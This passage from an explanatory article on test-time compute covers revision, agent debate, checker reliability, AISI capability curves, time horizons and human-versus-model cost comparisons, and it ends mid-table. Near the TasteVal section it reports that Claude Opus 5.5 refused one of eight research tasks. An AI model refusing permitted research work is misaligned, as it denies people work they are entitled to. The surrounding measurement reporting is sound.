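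Other selectors use more information than a count. A language model can read and judge the candidates, or software can run candidate programs on tests. OpenAI trained a scoring function to rank o1's thousand AIME attempts.

### Critique and revision

In the revision method, the model answers the problem, writes a critique of its answer and then writes a new answer with both in view. This is serial, since the last step depends on the first two. Let p be the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. Yang and colleagues give the change in the score as

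(1 − p)r − pd

Suppose a model gets 80% of problems right at first, and revision repairs 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. It gains 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 points, and loses 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 points, so the score falls from 80% to 76%. The repair rate is twice the spoiling rate, but the model starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. With the same two rates, a model that started at 50% would gain 5 points. Revision raises the score only if initial accuracy is below r/(r + d), where r is the repair rate and d is the spoiling rate. Here that threshold is two-thirds. A model with high initial accuracy therefore needs a much more reliable critic than a model with low initial accuracy.

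Zhang and colleagues built a system with a fairly reliable critic after training on very long responses had become too expensive. Their model writes a program and then judges it eight times. If all eight verdicts are favourable, it stops. Otherwise it rewrites the program in response to one of the unfavourable verdicts, for up to 16 rounds. The system submits the program with the largest number of favourable verdicts. If programs tie, it chooses the earliest, because a mistaken critique can spoil a correct program.

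One response of about 60,000 tokens per problem solved 34% of the 456 contest problems. Repeated revision raised this to 49% at 160,000 tokens and 55% at about 500,000, where it levelled off. Independent attempts, ranked by the same kind of verdict, reached only 45% at 160,000 tokens. Revision used tokens more efficiently because each new program responded to a specific criticism of the last one, whereas each independent attempt started from nothing. Parallel work is faster, though, and it still raised the score after revision had stalled. Sixteen parallel chains of revision solved 61%, using an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem, more than a hundred times the length of one response. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 at high effort scored about 46%.

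Even this specially trained critic missed many correct programs. In an experiment with an earlier version of the model and no revision, at least one of eight attempts was correct on about 54% of the problems, but choosing among them using eight verdicts per attempt gave a final score of only 48%.

### Teams of agents

In a typical debate between agents, several copies of a model first answer separately. Each then reads the others' answers and may change its own. After a few rounds, the system takes a vote. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) distinguishes debate from the previous methods by whether any agent reads another's output. If none does, the agents are only making independent attempts.

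Agents in a debate use many tokens reading each other's answers. Five agents debating for three rounds make 15 calls to the model. In each of the last two rounds, every agent also reads four answers, for a total of 40. If an answer is about as long as the problem statement, by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula the whole debate uses as many tokens as 35 single attempts. A fair test would therefore compare the debate with a vote over 35 attempts, but researchers have often compared a debate with one answer from one model.

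*PACE* re-examines nine published studies of agent teams. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, single answers averaged 67.0% across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, and debates among five agents averaged 71.5%. But a simple vote over the five answers the agents gave before debating scored 74.7%, so the discussion itself made the results worse. Across the studies, a team beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these it showed no advantage over a set of independent attempts. Six of the nine studies set out to test claims about agent teams sceptically, so the sample probably gives a less favourable picture of teams than the whole literature would.

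Copies of one model that all see the same problem have no new information to exchange, and discussion often spreads mistakes among them. The revision formula applies to each round of debate, where r is the rate at which discussion corrects an agent and d is the rate at which it misleads one. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment with an old 8-billion-parameter model, five debating agents all settled on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent attempts. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found, also with older models, that accuracy tended to rise and then fall as agents were added, while the number of tokens used grew with the square of the number of agents.

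Teams are more likely to do well when the agents hold different evidence, when they are different models that make different mistakes, or when something outside the team can check their work. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents search for evidence and publish short findings that the others can build on. The share of correct answers that rested on other agents' evidence rose from 9% with two agents to 24% with eight, and performance kept improving up to 128 agents. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that divides the work of writing programs and proving them correct into subgoals. With GPT-5, giving more computation to one team worked better than starting a second, independent team until the budget reached about 1,200 model calls. For a single agent working step by step, the equivalent point came after about 22 calls. Both systems divided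 a large task among their agents, unlike the debaters, who all repeated the same small task.

### The SELF-POT study

Another way to get a better answer is to pay for a better model. Yang and colleagues compared the two options in October 2026 with SELF-POT, a benchmark of 350 tasks: 60 competition mathematics problems, 100 programming problems, 160 office-style workflows in apps, and 30 tasks in a computer terminal. They fixed the set before running any of the methods on it. They tested five low-priced models and used a stronger one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as a reference that answered each task once.

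For a single answer in mathematics or programming, a model could use up to 131,072 tokens, about eight times the largest budget in the overthinking study. With double the limit, a model made two attempts and a simple rule chose between them. With four times the limit, it either made three attempts and then judged them itself, or wrote one answer, a critique and a revision. The models usually used fewer tokens than these limits allowed. The researchers counted the dollar cost of every call, including the calls for judging and criticism.

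The table gives the mathematics results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best low-priced model in that subject. Yang and colleagues calculated the voting result from the three attempts they had already collected. DeepSeek charges about half as much outside peak hours, as the last column shows.

| Method | Problems solved | Cost per problem | Cost at half price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, one answer | 76.7% | $0.051 | $0.026 |
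| Flash, critique and revision | 80.0% | $0.096 | $0.048 |
| Flash, three attempts and a vote | 83.3% | $0.144 | $0.072 |
| Flash, three attempts and its own judgement | 86.7% | $0.176 | $0.088 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one answer | 95.0% | $0.103 | – |

Three attempts and a judgement raised Flash's score by ten points at about three and a half times the cost. The gain amounted to only six problems and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. At peak prices, one answer from Opus was cheaper and better. At half price, Flash with this method cost less than Opus, so a buyer could reasonably choose it and accept the lower score.

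Flash had a correct attempt for 54 of the 60 problems and selected a correct one for 52 of them, so its score was 90% × 96%, or 86.7%. Even perfect selection would have left it three problems behind Opus, which solved 57. Qwen3-Next selected less reliably. At least one of its three attempts was correct for 38 problems, but it submitted correct answers to only 30, one fewer than when it answered once. A low price per token did not guarantee a low price per problem. With three attempts and a judgement, GLM-5 cost $0.618 per problem, six times as much as Opus, and scored 68.3%.

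In programming, the same method lowered the average score of the five models by 8.6 points. In most of the lost cases, the model never gave a usable choice, and the software then submitted nothing, even when it already had a correct program. GLM-5 had a correct program for 88 of the 100 problems but got credit for only 55. Yang and colleagues then applied a different rule to the same saved programs, submitting the first available one whenever the judgement failed. This raised the number of correct submissions across the five models from 376 to 437 out of 500 and turned the loss of 8.6 points into a gain of 3.6.

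A still better rule used the public examples that come with programming problems, which show a few inputs and the outputs they should produce. Yang and colleagues ran the saved programs on these examples and chose the one that matched the most. This picked a correct program in 453 of the 457 cases where one was available, and it cost 12–49% less than asking the model to judge. Extra answers could help Flash little, because it solved 99 of the 100 problems with one answer at $0.013 each.

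Extra computation did not improve the average result on workflows or terminal tasks. An agent cannot discard an attempt after it has sent an email or deleted a file, so the researchers had models compare plans before acting or review their progress as they worked. With regular reviews, Flash completed 55 workflows instead of 78. Some of the other models often failed to produce a plan or a choice in a usable form, so their results show little about whether comparing plans would help.

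### Why checkable tasks gain most

Running a program on examples checks it without relying on the model's evaluation of its own work. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that repeated attempts can provide coverage, but that reliable selection needs another source of information, such as tests or a proof checker. A perfect check always selects a correct attempt when there is one, so the final score equals coverage.

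*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows how quickly this advantage disappears as the checker gets worse. A model with about a billion parameters made 32 attempts at each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A single attempt was right 20.9% of the time, and a vote scored 45.5%. With a perfect checker, the score was 77.2%, the same as coverage. Reversing 10% of the checker's verdicts lowered the score to 53.1%, and reversing 30% lowered it to 28.7%, well below the vote. A checker that looked only at the answer's format scored 21.3%, barely better than a single attempt.

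Even a small error rate in the checker can greatly lower the success rate, because wrong attempts at a hard problem greatly outnumber right ones. Suppose 5% of attempts are correct, and a checker accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 45 of the 50 correct ones and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, so only 32% of the accepted attempts are correct. If the software submits the first attempt that the checker accepts, its success rate can never exceed 32%, however many attempts the model makes. If the checker accepted only 0.1% of wrong attempts, that limit would rise to 98%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves a general version of this result. An imperfect checker does almost as well as a perfect one when there are few attempts, but its false acceptances limit the success rate when there are many.

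Good checks help the other methods too. If software keeps any answer that passes its tests, revision can't spoil it, so d is close to zero and almost every repair is a gain. A failed test also gives the model something specific to fix. Checks are useful during training as well, because reinforcement learning needs a way to tell which attempts succeeded. Zhang and colleagues rewarded their model automatically whenever a program passed its tests. Automatic rewards would be much harder to set up for essays or business plans.

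Mathematics is only partly checkable in this sense. A computer can verify a formal proof, but the only reliable check on a numerical answer to a contest problem is usually the official solution, which the model does not have. Published results can mislead readers when researchers count a problem as solved if any of a hundred attempts matches the answer key. They are reporting coverage, and they have used the key to select the correct attempt. A programmer with a thorough set of tests could get close to that figure in practice, but a student with a hundred different answers to a contest problem would still have to choose one without the key.

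## Why a model's score depends on the budget

A capability curve plots a model's score against its budget. Suppose an evaluator gives a model up to 10 million tokens for each of 100 tasks and records how many tokens it has used when it first answers correctly. If the model has solved 40 tasks by 1 million tokens, 48 by 5 million and 52 by 10 million, the curve passes through 40%, 48% and 52% at those budgets. Another evaluator who stopped every run at 1 million tokens would report a score of 40% for the same model and tasks.

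### How to read a capability curve

According to *More compute, more capability* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a score is a lower bound if the curve is still rising where the evaluation stops. In the example, the last doubling of the budget added four points, so the model would probably score higher with 20 million tokens, but the curve doesn't show how much higher. If the last doubling had added nothing, 52% would be a reasonable estimate of what the model can do in that harness, though a better harness might still raise the score.

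Charts of score against budget usually show the budget on a logarithmic scale, as OpenAI's did for o1. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the score. In its example, a model scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of about 4.6 doublings. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

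The ranking of two models can reverse as the budget grows. Suppose model A scores 40% at 1 million tokens and gains 5 points with every tenfold increase, while model B scores 30% and gains 15 points. They tie at 45% at 10 million tokens, and B leads 60% to 50% at 100 million. If the human baseline is 55%, B is superhuman at 100 million tokens, even though it scores below A at 1 million.

METR, a research group, measures how long a task AI agents can complete. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) that in METR's curves, o1 did better at small token budgets than its successors o3 and GPT-5. METR drew the curves by cutting off long runs early, which may explain part of the difference. A model that works as if it has plenty of time may not have submitted anything by the cutoff.

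People's results also depend on how long they work. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared AI agents with past human contestants on open-ended problems, where a solution can always be improved. The agents improved quickly at first and then slowed, until they did worse than a set of independent attempts with the same total number of tokens. The people kept improving at a faster than linear rate. On problems like these, a model could be ahead of people after a short time but fall behind as both keep working.

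### The AI Security Institute study

The broadest measurement of these curves so far comes from McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They studied 12 models and seven benchmarks, though not every model on every benchmark. The main experiment covered three generations of models from each of two companies (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks:

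- TerminalBench, 86 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal
- SWE-Bench Pro, 100 tasks in real software projects
- FrontierMath, using 12 public problems from the mathematics benchmark described earlier
- Humanity's Last Exam, 100 expert-level questions from many academic subjects, without the multiple-choice ones
- HealthBench, 100 difficult medical conversations in which a judging model marks the replies against doctors' criteria

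Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether its submissions were correct, and five times without. The other two benchmarks covered cybersecurity, and AISI had already collected those results, always with feedback.

The researchers allowed 5–30 million tokens per run in the main experiment. This budget covers both what the model reads and what it writes, so an agent that rereads a long record at every step uses up its tokens quickly. When the record grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, but the software ended a run if a second model judged three or more consecutive submissions equivalent.

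The table compares the largest budget evaluators usually allow with the largest budget in the study. Gains are averages over the six models, in percentage points except for HealthBench, which uses its own points.

| Benchmark | Usual maximum (tokens) | Study maximum (tokens) | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.2 | 1.3 |
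| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 15.5 | 8.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The gains on the two programming benchmarks are small partly because of the budget they are measured from. TerminalBench sets a time limit for each task. The median limit is 15 minutes, but McFadyen and colleagues converted the longest, 3.3 hours, into 7.3 million tokens. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two benchmarks by about 25%, but doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. Most of that gain came before the budget reached the usual maximum.

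TerminalBench scores were also still rising at 10 million tokens for all six models, so they are lower bounds. But the test for "still rising" is lenient. A score counts as rising if, at the pace of the last doubling of tokens, a tenfold increase would add at least one point. That requires a gain of only 0.3 points in the last doubling, and two or three late successes among several hundred runs would be enough.

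On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models reached a plateau within the usual 16,000 tokens, and raising the budget 625-fold, to 10 million tokens, added almost nothing. But the models hardly used the extra budget. Every HealthBench run without feedback ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers. Since these models ran out of new answers in this harness, the plateau doesn't show what 10 million tokens of productive work on a medical question would achieve.

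A model's score also depends on how it divides its tokens between attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten shorter runs solved 60.6% of the questions between them, while one long run with the same total budget solved 41.7%. On FrontierMath, the difference was under three percentage points.

### Why newer models gain more

McFadyen and colleagues separate progress between generations into reach (the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs), reliability (how often it succeeds on those tasks) and efficiency (how few tokens it needs). They could do this for six of the benchmarks. Newer models had greater reach on all six and greater reliability on all except HealthBench. These models used fewer tokens on four, but showed no clear reduction on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

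Newer models therefore tend to be further ahead at large budgets than at small ones. On TerminalBench, FrontierMath and the set of short cybersecurity tasks, their curves also rose more steeply once they had begun to solve tasks. On the other three benchmarks, the slope had little or no relation to release date. These trends are suggestive at best, because the main experiment covered only six models from two companies. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

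*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) suggests that this is because some newer models can benefit from much longer reasoning than they were trained on. Early reasoning models such as o1 probably stopped improving at about the length they were trained on. A model with what Tillman calls "compute extrapolation" might be trained on tasks that each use up to 100,000 tokens of reasoning, yet keep improving at a million tokens or more, even though almost none of its training was on tasks that long. Tillman thinks AI companies began to master this only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. Outsiders can't easily test the idea, because companies don't publish how much computation they use per task in training. But it fits AISI's experience that extra budget rarely changed results until late 2025. If Tillman is right, a budget that was generous for one generation of models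 may be too small for the next.

### What feedback on correctness adds

A model that is told whether each submission is right gets help that people in a human baseline may not have had. AIME students get no such feedback, and the crowd workers who tried ARC-AGI-1 got it for only three attempts.

In both conditions of the AISI study, the software prompted the model after each submission to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. Without feedback, the software reported only that the answer had been saved. With feedback, it reported whether the answer was correct, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer.

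Feedback nearly doubled the gain on Humanity's Last Exam and made little difference to the other gains in the table. McFadyen and colleagues also measured the improvement from a model's first submission to its best. By this measure, they found that feedback raised the gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 9.3 to 25.2 points and the gain on SWE-Bench Pro from 12.7 to 16.0, with no significant effect on the other three benchmarks. An agent working at a terminal can already run its code and see the result, so a verdict from the grader adds less.

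Even without feedback, the scoring was more generous than an exam's. A run counted as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. The score therefore measures coverage, because the correct submission was picked out using the answer key. On Humanity's Last Exam, models needed about 12 submissions to get 90% of their improvement, far more than an exam would accept.

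Under the same rule, a run keeps any credit it has earned, so the published curves can never fall, even if a model later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

To check how much the results depended on this rule, the researchers rescored the runs without feedback, counting only the first submission and then only the last. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. They fell most on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then made it worse. The patterns for longer runs and parallel attempts held under all three rules, so scores still depend on the budget without feedback and under stricter scoring. The 8.3-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam is still a gain in coverage, and should not be added to a score that will be compared with the scores of people who gave one answer each.

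The cybersecurity benchmarks lack a no-feedback condition for comparison. The problem is probably smaller there, because success is usually evident to whoever attempts the task.

### Time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled professionals do most of the tasks first, to establish how long each one takes. The model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve can be written as

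p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the model's chance of success, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model has a 50% chance on an 8-hour task and an 80% chance on a 2-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 2 hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks. It is not the time the model spends working, which is usually much shorter.

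AISI estimated that the best models' 80% time horizon on its short cybersecurity tasks was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. For example, if horizons had been doubling every eight months at the smaller budget, they would have been doubling every five months at the larger one.

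A small budget lowers a time horizon because it cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI looked at the fewest tokens that any model had needed to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. This minimum rose roughly in proportion to the time a human needs for the task, or a little more slowly. AISI also gives rough totals of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Those totals grow faster than that trend, since under strict proportion an hour-long task would need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. Either way, a cap of 2.5 million tokens would let a model finish short tasks but stop it partway through many long ones.

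The 14-hour figure is uncertain. The longest task in AISI's set takes a person 12 hours, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* (May 2026), so the estimate extends beyond anything the models attempted. AISI also warned that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates would be too high to estimate time horizons reliably, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). METR has the same problem with its software tasks and considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Small choices in the analysis also matter more as models' horizons approach the length of the longest tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a curve-fitting correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older models.

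A model's estimated horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates horizons for models that answer without writing out any reasoning. It found that one model's horizon could differ between benchmarks by about a factor of ten, and that benchmarks with longer tasks tended to give longer horizons.

The budget also has an effect outside the uncertain end of the range. AISI reports that one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours between the same two budgets. Both values are well within the range of tasks tested, and this sixfold increase is close to the sevenfold increase for the best models.

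### More tokens for the same task, or longer tasks

Token use can rise because a model spends more tokens on the same task or because it takes on longer tasks. If a model spends 8 million tokens instead of 1 million on a task that takes a person an hour, it uses eight times as many tokens for each hour of human work it replaces. If it spends 1 million tokens on a one-hour task and 8 million on an eight-hour task, that rate stays the same.

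Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argues that only inference scaling should count as improving performance through test-time compute. He expects each model to have a range in which cost grows roughly in line with task length, as it does for people, followed by a range in which extra compute helps less and less. A better model extends the first range to longer tasks. He suspects that most of the progress in 2025 came from extending this range, and could therefore continue without making models expensive relative to people. He notes exceptions such as the AI gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which he thinks probably depended on spending much more on compute relative to human cost. He illustrates the argument with invented data, so it helps clarify the question but does not settle it.

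Ord had argued that the cost of reaching longer horizons was rising faster than the horizons themselves. He replied to Greenblatt the same day, agreeing that there was probably a harmless kind of growth in test-time compute and a problematic kind, but doubting that Greenblatt had found the right dividing line. In METR's data, horizons at small budgets grew much faster than cost, perhaps as the fifth power of cost for some models. Ord suggested dividing each curve at what he calls its "sweet spot", where returns stop increasing and begin to diminish. He added that the sweet spots of newer models could be more expensive than those of older ones, even relative to the length of the task.

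Greenblatt answered that METR's curves come from stopping agents early, so they do not show the best a model could do if it planned for a small budget. Ord accepted this. The objection weakens the evidence for the curves' very steep start, since an agent that saves its answer for the end will seem to improve suddenly.

In AISI's data, the horizon grew sevenfold when the token budget grew twentyfold, from 2.5 to 50 million. The cap per hour of human work at the horizon therefore rose from 1.25 million tokens to about 3.6 million. If models used a similar share of the cap in both cases, the longer horizon came partly from doing longer tasks at the old rate and partly from using nearly three times as many tokens per hour of work. This estimate is rough because it uses caps, and the number of tokens actually used per task would be a better measure.

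### Publishing curves and naming budgets

In the 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown, who helped develop OpenAI's o1, argues that a single benchmark number hides trends in both capability and safety. He proposes that evaluators report performance as a function of compute. He also wants companies to revise their preparedness frameworks to account for realistic use with a lot of compute. In these documents, companies commit to safeguards once a model reaches certain levels of dangerous ability.

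AISI's example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million shows why a safety threshold should name a budget. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards for any model that solves 20% of a set of dangerous tasks, but doesn't specify how many tokens the model can use. If the score rises by the same amount with each doubling of the budget, this model crosses the threshold at about 14 million tokens. The company could test it with 2 million tokens and release it without the safeguards, while still following its written policy.

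Choosing which budget to specify is harder. McFadyen and colleagues note that the upper end of a curve shows what well-funded groups could do, while the lower end shows what people with few resources could do. A threshold for a state-backed attacker should therefore be set at a much larger budget than one for a lone amateur. The unit also matters. A fixed number of dollars buys more tokens as they get cheaper, so a threshold in dollars becomes stricter over time than one in tokens.

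For many tests, cost is not a strong objection to measuring whole curves. AISI spent an average of about $10 per run with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, five runs at each of the 71 tasks in its cybersecurity set would cost about $3,550 per model. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. Cost is a more serious problem for these, and the paper describes a tool that stops testing once an estimate is precise or stable enough.

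Measuring a model's score at every budget need not take more compute than measuring it at the largest one. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task at the largest budget and recorded when the first correct answer appeared, which also gave them the score at every smaller budget. Greenblatt's objection applies here too, because a model might work differently if it were told that its budget was small. Separate runs at two or three budgets would show whether this changes the scores much.

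### Trading training compute for test-time compute

Some proposed AI rules set limits based on training compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has proposed banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Ord has warned that such limits could become ineffective if developers can make up for less training by using more compute for each answer.

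In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much test-time compute to reach the same score. The estimate comes from comparing how many tokens models with different amounts of training compute used to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. But that is only about 14 times as many tokens, not 25. Both values fall within the range of 10 to 100 times that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated earlier.

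Tokens are also an imperfect measure of computation. A model with ten times the training compute is usually larger, and a larger model does more computation per token. If developers split the increase evenly between a bigger model and more training data, the bigger model has √10, or about 3.2, times as many parameters. The smaller model then does only about 4.6 times as much computation as the bigger one when it generates 14 times as many tokens. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges this problem, and also that the training figures for most closed models are outside estimates.

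Even at the less favourable rate, the trade can reduce total computation for someone who needs few answers. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ operations instead of 10²⁵, saving 9 × 10²⁴, and each answer then takes 25,000 tokens instead of 1,000. If each token requires 2 × 10¹¹ operations, which is typical for a model with 100 billion parameters, each answer requires about 4.8 × 10¹⁵ more operations. The developer uses less computation overall until the model has given about 1.9 billion answers. A popular chatbot could pass that number within days, while a small group with one difficult project might never reach it.

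The exchange works only over a limited range, because every group of models in the data eventually reached a plateau. It also varies between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models that OpenAI released together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model had about nine times the training compute and generally scored higher at any given number of tokens. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from extra tokens, so the gap would have widened as both budgets grew. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in simulated customer service, the smaller model gained more.

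## Comparing people and models at equal time or cost

People also do better with more time, so a human baseline is only one point on a curve. Let H(b) be the score that a stated group of people reach with budget b, and M(b) the model's score with the same budget. The model is superhuman at budget b if

M(b) > H(b)

A model can meet this condition at one budget and fail it at another. Suppose a model scores 30 points after an hour and gains 4 with each doubling of time, while people score 6 after an hour and gain 12 with each doubling. After two hours, the model leads by 34 to 18. They tie at 42 after eight hours, and people lead by 66 to 50 after 32 hours.

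One way to summarise two such curves is to report the budget at which they cross, which is eight hours here. When the budget is in dollars, METR (2026) calls this point an "expenditure horizon". Another way is to compare how much time or money people and the model need to reach the same score. People need about 5 hours to score 34, and the model is 2.5 times as fast. But to score 50, people need only 12.7 hours, while the model needs 32 hours. In a separate note, METR (2026) observes that the ratio is the same at every score only if stretching one curve along the budget axis produces the other. The ratio is still useful when a model leads at every budget and the curves never cross.

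It is hard to measure how people's performance changes with the time they have, because experts are expensive and someone with a week for a problem will start differently from someone with a day. METR therefore recommends telling both people and agents their budget in advance.

### RE-Bench and the crossing point

METR's RE-Bench (2024) gave human experts and AI agents the same open-ended problems in AI research and engineering. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), a chapter of its annual AI review, the best AI systems scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. The experts were narrowly ahead at eight hours and scored twice as high as the AI systems at 32 hours. The 32 hours were a total across separate attempts, so the result doesn't show what one expert would achieve in a single 32-hour attempt.

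The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview with a METR researcher, explains why the order changed. The experts got little done in the first two hours because they needed time to understand the problem, but then they kept improving. The agents made progress almost immediately but later tended to get stuck in loops. The experts' slow start also makes the agents' fourfold lead sound more impressive than it was, since a ratio becomes large when the lower score is close to zero.

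METR later measured a crossing point in dollars. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. By 2026 contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors and had a language model estimate the work behind each record. It concluded that people needed about 16 hours for each further 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

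Six AI models then worked alone on a recent record, with up to $10,000 each for tokens and experiments. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, improving the record by about 1.5%. Running the same agent twice would not necessarily double the gain. METR suggests that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second run would mostly be limited to the same ones.

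The crossing point depends heavily on how much a 1% improvement is estimated to cost people. If the estimate is $1,000 instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120. If it is $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. Such changes alter METR's dollar figures but leave its ranking of models mostly unaffected. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that newer models were already available when the results came out.

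### TasteVal

In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a more recent test of AI research, the best model beat the human baseline on a budget much larger than two hours. *TasteVal* set eight research problems, including curating training data and protecting a model against malicious prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to measure how well someone chooses experiments and interprets the results, separately from programming skill, so the person or model under test only designed the experiments. The same AI programmer, Claude Opus 4.8, carried them out for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computation on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, and 120 hours of wall-clock time.

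Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and paid them to spend 4–16 hours reading about the relevant field before they began. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt at each task became its baseline, so the overall baseline combines the work of different experts.

Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as this baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This ratio compares the compute needed to reach the same score, not the scores themselves. If the expert needed the full 40 chip-hours to reach a score, a model with this efficiency would need about 17. Jaffe and Sherburn average the ratios over very different tasks using a geometric mean, so a model that was ten times as efficient on one of two tasks and about half as efficient on the other would also average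 2.3.

A direct comparison with the experts doesn't measure how far a model exceeds their best score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with an older one, Claude Opus 5.0, and convert the result into human terms.

The study partly favours people, because it compares the best of at least two human attempts with the model's average over six runs. It also partly favours the model, because the 40 hours cover only experiments and the model could write unlimited tokens between them. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think at length between experiments, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38% and its total cost by 53%, although the efficiency gain was not statistically significant. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks, but this hardly affects its result, which was 2.25 when they scored both it and the experts on the other seven.

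The tasks were tidier than most research, with a fast and reliable score for every experiment. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half on versions of four tasks that hid the scoring rule. With so few tasks, the fall could be due to chance. The experts never tried those versions, so it is unclear how much their efficiency would have fallen.

These results suggest that newer agents stall less than the agents of 2024. In the last 10 of the 40 chip-hours, 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs still found an improvement, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. But the budget was only 40 chip-hours, and experts might overtake the models at 400. The experts with the best attempts also handled noise more carefully. They measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

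A complete run cost an average of $9,123 with an expert, including wages of $119 an hour, and $282 with Opus 5.5. The expert's runs therefore cost about 32 times as much, while the model was only 2.3 times as efficient in chip-hours.

### The price of o3-preview's score

People did better than o3-preview, the model OpenAI showed in December 2024, when the two were compared on cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model scored 75.7% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with six attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times as much computation. It wrote about 57 million tokens per puzzle in the larger run. Ord calculated that this is about 43 million words, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task*.

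OpenAI was not selling o3-preview, so there was no price to apply to those tokens. ARC Prize used the prices of other OpenAI models instead, and changed its choice twice. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) recorded an original cost of $6,677 for a six-attempt run on 400 public puzzles. The run used 111 million tokens, so the price was about $60 per million. ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, which was ten times as high, in March 2025, and to o3-pro's $80 per million in December 2025. The table applies each price to the tokens used on the hidden puzzles.

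| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Cost per puzzle, 6 attempts | Cost per puzzle, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
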